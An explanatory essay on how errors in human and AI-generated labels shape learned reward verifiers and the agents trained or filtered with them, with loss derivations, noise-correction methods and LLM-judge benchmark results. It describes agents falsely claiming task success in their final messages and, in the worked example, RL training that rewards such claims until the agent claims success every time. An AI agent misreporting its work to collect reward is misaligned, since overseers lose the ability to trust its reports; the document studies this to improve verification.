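# How the accuracy of human-expert and AI-generated labels affects learned reward verifiers and the agents that depend on them

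## How labels become verifiers and verifiers steer agents

A reward verifier is a model that judges whether an AI agent has done what someone asked. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as operating a browser, editing the files of a software project or running a data analysis, until it reports that it has finished. That report may be wrong, so developers want an independent check. For many tasks nobody can write a program to do the checking, so developers train a model to do it from examples. Each example pairs an attempt with a label, a recorded judgment such as "this attempt succeeded". Labels traditionally come from human experts, but stronger language models now supply many of them. The accuracy of the labels partly determines how good the verifier becomes and how much the agent gains from it.

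### From attempt to label

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an alternating sequence of screenshots and actions, (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T), where T is the number of steps. The paper's verifier takes the goal and the trajectory and returns a score, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes the agent's reasoning in the trajectory, so each step consists of a thought, an action and the observation the environment returns.

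An annotator is the expert, crowd worker or language model that labels a trajectory. Some tasks can be labeled without one. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a project that trains verifiers for coding agents, takes its labels from executable tests, starting from a public pool of 258,000 trajectories, of which 155,000 passed and 103,000 failed. But such checks exist only where someone has written them. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for agents that operate computers, they are also useless on old recordings whose live environment no longer exists.

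Labeling also requires a definition of success. Rosset and colleagues use two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process label records how well the agent handled the parts under its control. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall fails on outcome but can still earn full process credit. Sun and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even when the answer is correct. Two careful annotators with different instructions can therefore disagree about the same trajectory, so a label should be called accurate only relative to a stated standard.

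To measure how accurate annotators and verifiers are, researchers compare them with gold labels, which are human judgments that they treat as the truth. Gold labels are more expensive than ordinary human labels. Sun and colleagues have three people label every trajectory independently, and if the three disagree, two senior reviewers go through the trajectory together and decide. Rahman and colleagues use two annotators and a third to resolve disagreements, and they discard the few cases that remain unresolved.

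### Two ways to train a verifier

The commonest set-up treats verification as classification. Developers take a pretrained language model and add a small output layer, so that the model returns one number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded. The label y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over all examples:

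loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Suppose the verifier outputs p = 0.9. If the label is "success", the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11. If the label is "failure", the loss is −log 0.1, about 2.30, and training pushes p down hard. If the verifier cannot tell ten trajectories apart, and seven are labeled "success" and three "failure", the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. The verifier therefore learns how often annotators call such trajectories successes, which matches how often they really succeed only to the extent that the labels are correct.

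The other set-up starts from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the model, usually under the name of preference model or reward model, learns a score r for each. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

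P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would be about 2.13.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and no score naturally marks the line between failure and success. The model can rank one failed attempt above another without indicating that both failed. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer in preference data is often just better than the alternative, and not necessarily correct. Developers can also build pairs from known outcomes, with a successful attempt chosen over a failed one, but the loss is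 still pairwise and the scores still lack a zero point.

An outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, while a process reward model learns from a label for each step. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train both with cross-entropy loss, but for the process model they average it over the steps up to the first wrong one. At test time, they use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The training method relies on the common assumption that every step after the first wrong one is also wrong. This assumption fits agents poorly because they can recover from errors. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it is a decision that changes the state of things, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Under their definition,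 a trajectory can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it.

### Verifiers that write before they score

A verifier with only an output layer is discriminative, meaning that it takes in text and returns a number. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the model's ability to write. In the plain version, the prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as its next word. In the fuller version, the model writes a line-by-line check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No".

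An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why writing out the check might help. In a word problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution reads smoothly but charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A discriminative verifier has to detect the missed "each" while producing only a single score, whereas a generative verifier can redo the calculation and compare the answers. They also sample up to 32 written checks of the same solution and average the resulting "Yes" probabilities, so a mistake in one check has less effect.

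Training now needs written checks as well as labels. People can write the checks, but this is expensive. The usual shortcut, which Lee and colleagues describe as consensus filtering, is to have another language model write a check with a verdict and to keep the check only if the verdict matches the known label. A check with bad reasoning passes this filter about half the time by luck, so Zhang and colleagues also show the writing model a reference solution. Where a label is wrong, the filter keeps the checks that argue for the wrong verdict.

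Generative verifiers and judges both produce text and a verdict, but a judge is a general language model that developers prompt to score an answer or a trajectory, with no further training for that task. Judges matter here both as alternatives to trained verifiers and as annotators that produce the labels for training them.

### Selection, filtering and reward

A finished verifier can steer an agent in three ways.

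In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N attempts at a task, the verifier scores them all, and the system returns the attempt with the highest score. The agent does not change, so a verifier mistake affects only one answer. Selection depends only on the order of the scores within a task, so a verifier that scores every attempt too high by the same large amount can still pick the best attempt every time.

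Filtering uses the verifier to choose training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model produces many answers per prompt (typically 10 to 30 or more), a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web agents. A strong model attempts the tasks, and smaller agents are trained only on the trajectories that pass three separate verifiers. One checks correctness, another efficiency, and the third whether the agent asked the user before irreversible steps such as a payment. On live websites, the correctness check scores the trajectory against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and requires at least 0.8 out of 1. The agents learn to imitate a failure if the verifiers accept a bad trajectory, and developers lose some training data if the verifiers reject a good one.

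The third use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts tasks and each attempt receives a score. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. When a task takes many steps, the agent usually receives one reward at the end of the trajectory, and that reward applies to every action in it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25. The accepted attempts are then 0.75 above average and the rejected ones 0.25 below (the algorithm usually rescales these differences by the spread of the group). If one of the accepted attempts actually failed, the update reinforces it as strongly as the real success. Researchers call the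 method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, when the reward comes from checking the answer, whether by a fixed rule or with a verifier.

### Measuring a verifier

Take 100 trajectories with gold labels, 40 successes and 60 failures, and suppose a verifier gives these verdicts:

| | Verifier: success | Verifier: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: success | 36 | 4 | 40 |
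| Gold label: failure | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label: (36 + 45) / 100 = 81%.
- The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier marks as successes: 15 / 60 = 25%.
- The false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it marks as failures: 4 / 40 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of attempts marked as successes that really succeeded: 36 / 51, or about 71%.

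Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The verifier marks 51% of attempts as successes and the gold labels mark 40%. If their verdicts were independent, they would still agree on 0.51 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 49.8% of cases. Kappa divides the observed agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. With 81% observed agreement, kappa is (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 0.62. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Computing kappa requires only two sets of verdicts, so it can also measure agreement between two annotators when the correct labels are unknown.

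The verifier in the table is lenient, but its accuracy alone would not show this. Sun and colleagues therefore report the share of successes accepted (here 90%), the share of failures caught (75%), and the mean of the two, which they call balanced accuracy.

Accuracy and precision also depend on the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose the same verifier, with the same two error rates, is used on harder tasks where only 10 attempts in 100 succeed. It accepts 9 real successes and about 22 failures, so its precision drops from 71% to 29%. Its accuracy is about 77%. A useless verifier that rejects everything would have an accuracy of 90%, but its kappa would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%.

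### Label accuracy, verifier accuracy and agent success

Three easily confused percentages recur in the literature on verifiers. Label accuracy is the share of training labels that are correct. Verifier accuracy is the share of the verifier's verdicts that match gold labels on held-out trajectories. The agent's success rate is the share of tasks it actually completes.

In the example above, the agent's success rate is 40% and the verifier's accuracy is 81%. The table does not show label accuracy, because the labels that trained the verifier belong to other trajectories. Label accuracy could be higher or lower than 81%. Someone who used this verifier to grade the agent would report a success rate of 51%, and people often mistake this kind of figure for the agent's actual success rate.

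None of these numbers determines the next. Testing a verifier against labels from the annotator who supplied its training data measures how well it copies that annotator, including the annotator's errors. A better verifier can raise an agent's success rate through selection only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. If an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60, its success rate under best-of-N selection is 40% with any verifier.

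### Why language models became annotators

The main reason is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Trajectories are more expensive to label because an annotator has to read them. They run from a few steps to hundreds, and the decisive step may appear in a single screenshot in the middle. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours on gold labels for 1,019 trajectories, or about 47 minutes each including all reviews, and they estimate that training a verifier takes about a hundred times as many labelled trajectories. Labelling that many at the same rate would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Experts can work faster if they check less thoroughly, but then their labels lose the quality that justified the expense.

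AI-generated labels cost less than human labels but tend to contain different mistakes. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI-generated preference data as low in noise and high in bias. Noise here means random errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, that are unrelated to a trajectory's content once its true outcome is given. Bias means systematic errors that follow some feature the verifier can also see. For example, if a language model accepts every trajectory that ends in a confident claim of success, a verifier trained on its labels can learn to do the same.

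## What theory predicts when labels are wrong

In theory, two short formulas describe how label errors affect agents. The first uses the annotator's error rates to predict what the verifier learns. The second uses the verifier's error rates to predict how often the attempts it accepts are successful. The first formula assumes that label errors are random, and its predictions change considerably when they are not.

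### What a verifier learns from random errors

Let q be the share of successes in a group of trajectories that the verifier cannot tell apart, and let a and b be the annotator's false positive and false negative rates. Suppose the label noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the trajectory succeeded.

A "success" label can then arise in two ways. Either the attempt succeeded and the annotator recognized it, which has probability (1 − b)·q, or the attempt failed and the annotator missed the failure, which has probability a·(1 − q). Adding the two gives

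P(label is "success") = a + (1 − a − b)·q

With enough data, a verifier trained with cross-entropy outputs this number instead of q. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same relation for a family of training objectives.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a trajectory that certainly failed gets a score of 0.2 and one that certainly succeeded gets 0.9. Between these, the score rises in a straight line with the true probability of success, so the trajectories stay in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, concludes that a classifier that has learned the noisy frequencies correctly has the same ROC curve as one that has learned the clean ones. (The ROC curve plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted as the cut-off moves.) One then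 only has to find the right cut-off. Best-of-N selection uses no cut-off, so random label errors shouldn't hurt it once the training set is large enough.

All of this requires a + b to be below 1. An annotator who calls 60% of attempts successes without looking at them has a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, so a + b equals 1, the line is flat, and the labels contain no information. If a + b is above 1, the order reverses.

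Label errors affect comparisons in much the same way. If an annotator picks the wrong answer in a share e of pairs, the probability of choosing A over B changes from P to e + (1 − 2e)·P. A true score difference of 2 points corresponds to P = 0.88. With e = 0.1, the observed frequency falls to 0.80, and a reward model fitted to that pair would still score the better answer higher, but by only about 1.4 points.

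### Where the cut-off falls

Developers often accept an attempt when the verifier's output is at least 0.5. Setting a + (1 − a − b)·q equal to 0.5 and solving for q shows what this means in terms of the true probability:

q = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the verifier accepts some attempts that are more likely to have failed than succeeded. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the cut-off stays at 0.5 if the two error rates are equal. If the annotator has a = 0.55 and b = 0.2, a verifier trained on those labels outputs at least 0.55 for every attempt. It therefore accepts them all, even though it may rank them very well.

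Someone who knows a and b can repair this by moving the cut-off to a + (1 − a − b)/2, which is 0.55 in the running example. Another repair changes the training loss. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) sets out the method, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss if the label is "success" and L₀ the loss if it is "failure". The corrected losses are

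for a "success" label: [(1 − a)·L₁ − b·L₀] / (1 − a − b)

for a "failure" label: [(1 − b)·L₀ − a·L₁] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the verifier outputs 0.9 for an attempt that succeeded. The ordinary loss is 0.11 if the attempt is labeled a success and 2.30 if it is labeled a failure. The corrected losses are −0.21 and 2.93. The annotator labels successful attempts correctly 90% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label. Individual corrected losses can be negative, as *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, but only the average affects what the verifier eventually learns.

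### Errors that follow the content

More data removes the effect of random errors because the wrong labels are outvoted by right ones on similar trajectories. Take failed attempts that look alike, with a = 0.2. If the training set holds five of them, the majority of their labels is wrong about 6% of the time. With 25 of them, the figure is well under 0.1%. (A large model that makes many passes over a small training set may memorize individual labels instead, and then this averaging doesn't happen.)

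Label error rates can depend on the trajectory's visible features x, which theorists call instance-dependent noise. Suppose the annotator accepts a failed attempt with probability a(x) and rejects a successful one with probability b(x), and let q(x) be the true probability of success given x. The verifier then learns a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))·q(x), and more data only makes its estimate of this quantity more precise. If the annotator accepts every failed attempt of some recognizable kind, then a(x) = 1 for that kind, and collecting more examples of it doesn't correct the error.

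A verifier can still give correct verdicts when label error rates depend on a trajectory's content. Suppose it can determine the outcome from the trajectory, so that q(x) is always 0 or 1. It then learns a(x) for failures and 1 − b(x) for successes, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the right verdict wherever both rates are below 0.5. The annotator therefore has to be right more often than not on every recognizable kind of trajectory, which is a stricter requirement than being right on average.

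Two annotators who both accept 20% of failures can produce verifiers of different accuracy, depending on how concentrated their errors are. If one annotator errs only on a recognizable half of the failures, accepting 40% of those, the verifier learns to give them a 0.4 probability of being correct. That is below a cutoff of 0.5, so it rejects them all, and its false positive rate is 0%, better than the annotator's 20%. If the other errs only on a recognizable quarter, accepting 80% of those, the verifier learns a probability of 0.8 and accepts them all, which raises its false positive rate to 25%.

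In general, a better training method cannot overcome the problem of wrong labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that for any method, there are problems on which its error exceeds the best achievable error by an amount proportional to the average noise rate, however many noisy labels it gets. The paper concludes that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. *Label Noise* (2024) finds that plain training, which ignores the noise, comes close to the best worst-case guarantee available to any method. This is a reason to expect little from elaborate methods, but it does not make systematic errors less of a concern.

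One assumption that does help is a ceiling on the error rates. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) proposes training only on "distilled" examples, whose labels match those the best possible classifier on clean data would give. If these examples cover the same range of inputs as the full data, training on them converges to that classifier. A ceiling on the error rates makes it possible to identify some of them. Suppose the annotator's false positive rate is at most A on every kind of trajectory. If at most half the trajectories of some kind are successes, the frequency of "success" labels among them cannot exceed (1 + A)/2. Any kind with a higher frequency must therefore consist mostly of successes. When A is 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. If the annotator always accepts some kind of failure, A is 1 and the threshold is also 1, so the method cannot identify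 any successes.

The remaining option is to buy clean labels and use them well. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines AI and expert labels so that, with a chosen probability, the overall share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit. The AI model gives each example a label and an uncertainty score. Experts check a random sample, which the procedure uses to compute an upper bound on the errors that would remain if it kept all AI labels below a given uncertainty. It sets the threshold where this bound reaches the limit and sends every example with higher uncertainty to experts.

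The guarantee limits the number of errors but not where they occur. With a limit of 5%, 50 labels in 1,000 may still be wrong, and if all 50 share a visible feature, the verifier can learn that pattern. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model is confident but wrong on one group and uncertain but right on another, so experts spend nearly all their effort on the group that was already labeled correctly. They propose adjusting the uncertainty scores separately for each cluster of examples, which helps if someone has identified the right clusters.

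### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 300. An annotator with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 correctly labels 270 of the successes and 560 of the 700 failures, so the labels are 83% accurate.

Suppose first that the errors are random and that the verifier can determine the outcome from the trajectory. Given enough such runs, it learns to output 0.9 for successes and 0.2 for failures. With the 0.5 cut-off, the verifier is 100% accurate even though 17% of its training labels were wrong.

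Suppose instead that the annotator believes whatever the agent reports in its final message. The agent falsely claims success in 20% of its failed runs, and it reports failure in 10% of its successful runs because it doesn't realize it has succeeded. The labels have the same error rates and accuracy as before. But the final message now predicts every label exactly, so the verifier learns to rely on that message. The verifier's accuracy therefore stays at 83%, however much data it is trained on.

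Developers without gold labels may test both verifiers on fresh labels from the annotator who believes the final message:

| | Accuracy against true outcomes | Accuracy against the annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that reads the outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Verifier that copies the annotator | 83% | 100% |

The test ranks the verifiers in the wrong order. Random errors do much less harm. If the annotator mislabels a share e of both successes and failures at random, a verifier's measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e) times its true accuracy, in line with a result in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*. With e = 0.17, a perfect verifier scores 83% and a verifier with 90% true accuracy scores about 76%. Both scores are too low, but the better verifier still ranks higher. The next section covers the evidence on how closely real annotators resemble the one who believes the agent.

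### From verifier errors to selected attempts

The second link starts from the verifier's own error rates. Let p now be the agent's success rate, FPR the verifier's false positive rate and TPR the share of successful attempts it accepts, which is one minus its false negative rate. Accepted successes make up p·TPR of all attempts and accepted failures (1 − p)·FPR, so

success rate among accepted attempts = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

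This is the precision from the previous section, written in terms of rates. The table applies it to two verifiers that are equally accurate at p = 0.3. The lenient one has the same error rates as the verifier that copied the annotator.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| FPR | 0.2 | about 0.029 |
| Accuracy at p = 0.3 | 83% | 83% |
| Success rate among accepted attempts at p = 0.3 | 66% | 88% |
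| Success rate among accepted attempts at p = 0.05 | 19% | 48% |
| Attempts needed per accepted attempt at p = 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Attempts needed per accepted attempt at p = 0.05 | 4.3 | 19 |

The strict verifier rejects half of the real successes, but a much smaller share of the attempts it accepts are failures. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 for the lenient verifier and 17.5 for the strict one. Halving the false positive rate doubles this ratio, whereas raising TPR from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth. When filtering training data from a surplus of attempts, false positives therefore usually do more harm than false negatives.

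An average over many tasks can hide how poor the filtered data are on the harder ones. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 55% and half have 5%. The average is again 30%, and 66% of the attempts the lenient verifier accepts are again successes. But successes make up 85% of accepted attempts on the easier tasks and only 19% on the harder ones, where the agent has the most to learn.

A verifier that outputs a score lets developers choose a point on its ROC curve by moving the cut-off. *ROC-N-Reroll* proves that, on a given task, the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both best-of-N selection and drawing attempts until one passes a cut-off. With unlimited attempts, a developer could keep raising the cut-off, and the curve near zero false positives would determine the limit on accuracy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier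 errors, note that measurements with a small compute budget cannot predict this limit. A verifier's average accuracy is also a poor predictor, because the limit concerns only the few failed attempts that the verifier scores highest.

### Random errors in the reward

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model the verifier as a noisy channel that sometimes flips the true reward from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A rule-based checker produces a false negative if it rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, and a judge produces a false positive if it accepts a wrong solution because of a superficial cue.

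Let a and b now be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, and assume again that its errors are random. A successful attempt receives an expected reward of 1 − b and a failed one receives a. The difference is 1 − a − b, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and it also equals TPR − FPR. Random errors shrink it, but they reverse its sign only if a + b exceeds 1.

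GRPO compares each reward with the group average. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed (p = 0.3), and the verifier accepts 20% of failures (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of successes (b = 0.1). The average reward is then 0.41. A success scores on average 0.49 above it and a failure 0.21 below it. With true rewards, these gaps would be 0.70 and 0.30, so the errors multiply both by 0.7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors have slightly increased, and the factor falls to about 0.65. Training still makes progress, because the verifier accepts real successes more often than failures.

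Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how the success rate changes during GRPO training:

rate of change of p = η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If J is positive, p rises toward 1, and if J is negative, p falls toward 0. If J is 0, p does not change systematically. The size of J affects only how fast p changes. Learning also requires some initial successes, because at p = 0 the right-hand side of the equation is 0 with any verifier.

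El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) find in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors lower the final success rate as well. The results differ because only this analysis includes a KL penalty, a term that many developers add to keep the model close to its starting point. Errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower success rate, and longer training may not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi also give this explanation for the difference. Even without a penalty, slower learning can produce a worse final agent if the compute budget is fixed.

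J can be well below 1 in practice. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of three off-the-shelf reward models, two on mathematics and one on code. Those rates give J values of about 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, arithmetic can undo the shrinkage. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r by

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

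With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Real successes are accepted 90% of the time and average a reward of 1, while real failures are accepted 20% of the time and average 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, although no individual reward equals the true value of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) brought this idea into reinforcement learning from the work of Natarajan and colleagues on noisy labels.

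The drawback is higher variance. Wang and colleagues show that, for a simple learning algorithm, the number of samples needed grows by a factor on the order of 1 / (1 − a − b)² at most. This factor is about 2 when a + b = 0.3 and 100 when a + b = 0.9.

The correction shifts all rewards by one constant and scales them by another. GRPO's normalization removes both changes, so the correction has no effect if it is applied beforehand. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the spread of the noisy rewards with an estimate of the spread that true rewards would have. Dr. GRPO, a variant, doesn't divide by the spread, so the correction works directly, but it only multiplies every update by 1 / (1 − a − b). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Such a change matters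 when a KL penalty or a fixed budget limits training, but it cannot change which attempts the verifier rewards.

The forward correction of Cai and colleagues reweights the terms of the update so that its expected direction matches the one true rewards would give, and it requires only the false negative rate, b. One suitable pair of weights is b for an accepted attempt and −(1 − b) for a rejected one. A real success then has an average weight of (1 − b)·b − b·(1 − b) = 0, whatever the false positive rate, a, is. A real failure has an average weight of −(1 − a − b), so the update makes failures less likely relative to successes. The weights stay moderate under heavy noise because the formula never divides by 1 − a − b.

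Developers still have to estimate the error rates. For the forward correction, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based verifier rejected, which gives a running estimate of b. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems, corrupt half of the correct answers, and count the reward model's mistakes on both halves. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own, in which case this procedure underestimates a.

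Their guarantee also requires a lot of data: about 1,800 successes and 1,800 failures to estimate 1 − a − b within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, when that value is 0.7. That much data is easy to collect for math problems with known answers. At the 47 minutes per trajectory that Sun and colleagues spent on gold labels, it would take about 2,800 hours.

Both corrections assume that errors depend only on the true outcome. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong annotations in practice depend on the question, and the forward correction did not help in their tests. Training can also undermine the assumption. Egashira and colleagues explain that random errors keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

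For the verifier that goes by the agent's final message, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 at the start, so J is 0.7. But this verifier gives a reward of 1 to a failed run that confidently claims success and 0 to a successful run that doesn't, so training favors claiming success whether or not the agent has succeeded. As the agent comes to claim success every time, a rises to 1, b falls to 0 and J falls to 0. Learning then stops at whatever success rate the agent has reached. Along the way, a backward correction that still uses the original rates would give a reward of 1.14 for every false claim.

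## How accurate human experts and language models are as annotators

To measure an annotator's accuracy, researchers need trajectories whose true outcomes they know. For open-ended computer tasks, other annotators usually provide these outcomes as gold labels, so a study of label accuracy can be no more reliable than those labels. Even careful gold labels contain some errors, and both experts and language models tend to accept failed attempts that look finished.

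### How the OSReward gold labels came about

Sun and colleagues built the OSReward benchmark to test judges on 1,019 trajectories from the web, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Six graduate students in computer science did the first round of labeling. They tried the applications beforehand, replayed each trajectory step by step, and wrote down a reason for every verdict so that later reviewers could check their reasoning.

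Three of them labeled each of 1,128 trajectories independently, and all three agreed on 75%. On a yes-or-no question, three people can only split two to one, so one pair in three still agrees in the remaining cases. Any two annotators therefore agreed 83.3% of the time. With 43% successes, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. (Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" value of 0.797 for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, without explaining the calibration.)

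Senior reviewers went through the 282 cases where the annotators disagreed and removed 109 trajectories with quality problems. A further review of 373 candidates for a harder subset still found 18 wrong labels, or nearly 5%. The error rate among easy trajectories is probably lower. But most of the unanimous labels were never rechecked, so an error that all three annotators shared would have stayed in.

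### How 27 judges did on the same trajectories

Sun and colleagues then gave 27 general models the same job under identical conditions. Each model read the task, the agent's thoughts and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots, then returned a verdict. The table shows six of the models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
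|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

The hard subset contains 284 trajectories, 70% of them failures, and human annotators disagreed on most of the 284. On this subset, accuracy falls to 69.7% for the best judge and 52% on average across all judges. A judge that rejected every trajectory would be about as accurate as the best judge, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

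This collapse looks less bad compared with human accuracy. When three annotators split two to one, at most two of them are right, so the average human label on split trajectories was correct at most 67% of the time. The best judges are right about 67% of the time on a subset made up mostly of split trajectories.

Most judges are too lenient. Across all judges combined, wrongly accepted failures outnumber wrongly rejected successes three to one, and even for the strongest judges the ratio is about two to one. In two thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the run anyway. For example, one task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's account reads as if the task were finished.

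One exception is GPT-5.2, which catches 92% of failures but rejects 27% of real successes. Sun and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks accounts for at least 48% of every judge's errors, but that cannot be true of GPT-5.2 given these rates.

This leniency matters for training because a verifier averages out label errors only on kinds of trajectory that the annotator usually labels correctly. On the failures in the hard subset, 17 of the 27 judges were wrong more than half the time. If those failures share a visible feature, such as a confident closing message that nothing on the screen supports, a verifier trained on these judges' labels would learn to accept them.

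### What the verdicts depend on

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which ones mattered. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Showing three screenshots instead of five moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, which is no more than the 6–9% that change by chance when the same judge runs twice on the same input with some randomness in its output.

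They conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative more than on the screen, and therefore accept false claims of success. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The text includes a log of what the agent did as well as what it said about it, and the judges seem to rely more on the log. A fall in accuracy also shows that the text is informative, not that it misleads. A more direct test would replace the confident closing message of failed runs with a neutral one and count how many verdicts change. The second claim does get some support from the fact that judges accepted many runs that wrongly claimed success, even though the prompt warned them that the action history might do so.

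In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 phone-task trajectories, each labeled by two to four of nine graduate students. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt, was 90.9% accurate. Giving the judges 48 screenshots instead of one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model, while adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Of the two models whose failures they examined closely, one mostly erred by accepting failed runs and the other by rejecting successful ones.

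The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues varied the screenshots while the judge could still read the agent's thoughts, and screenshots may add little for a judge that already has a fluent account of the run. The judge with 48 screenshots saw no thoughts, so it had to rely more on the images, which were also spread over the whole run instead of coming only from the end.

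The judges also tend to make the same mistakes. The top judges' verdicts on the OSReward trajectories agree at a kappa of about 0.71, and models from the same company agree only slightly more than models from different companies. A majority vote of the best three is about one point more accurate than the best single judge. For 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in the pool gives the right verdict, but a vote doesn't identify which judge is right.

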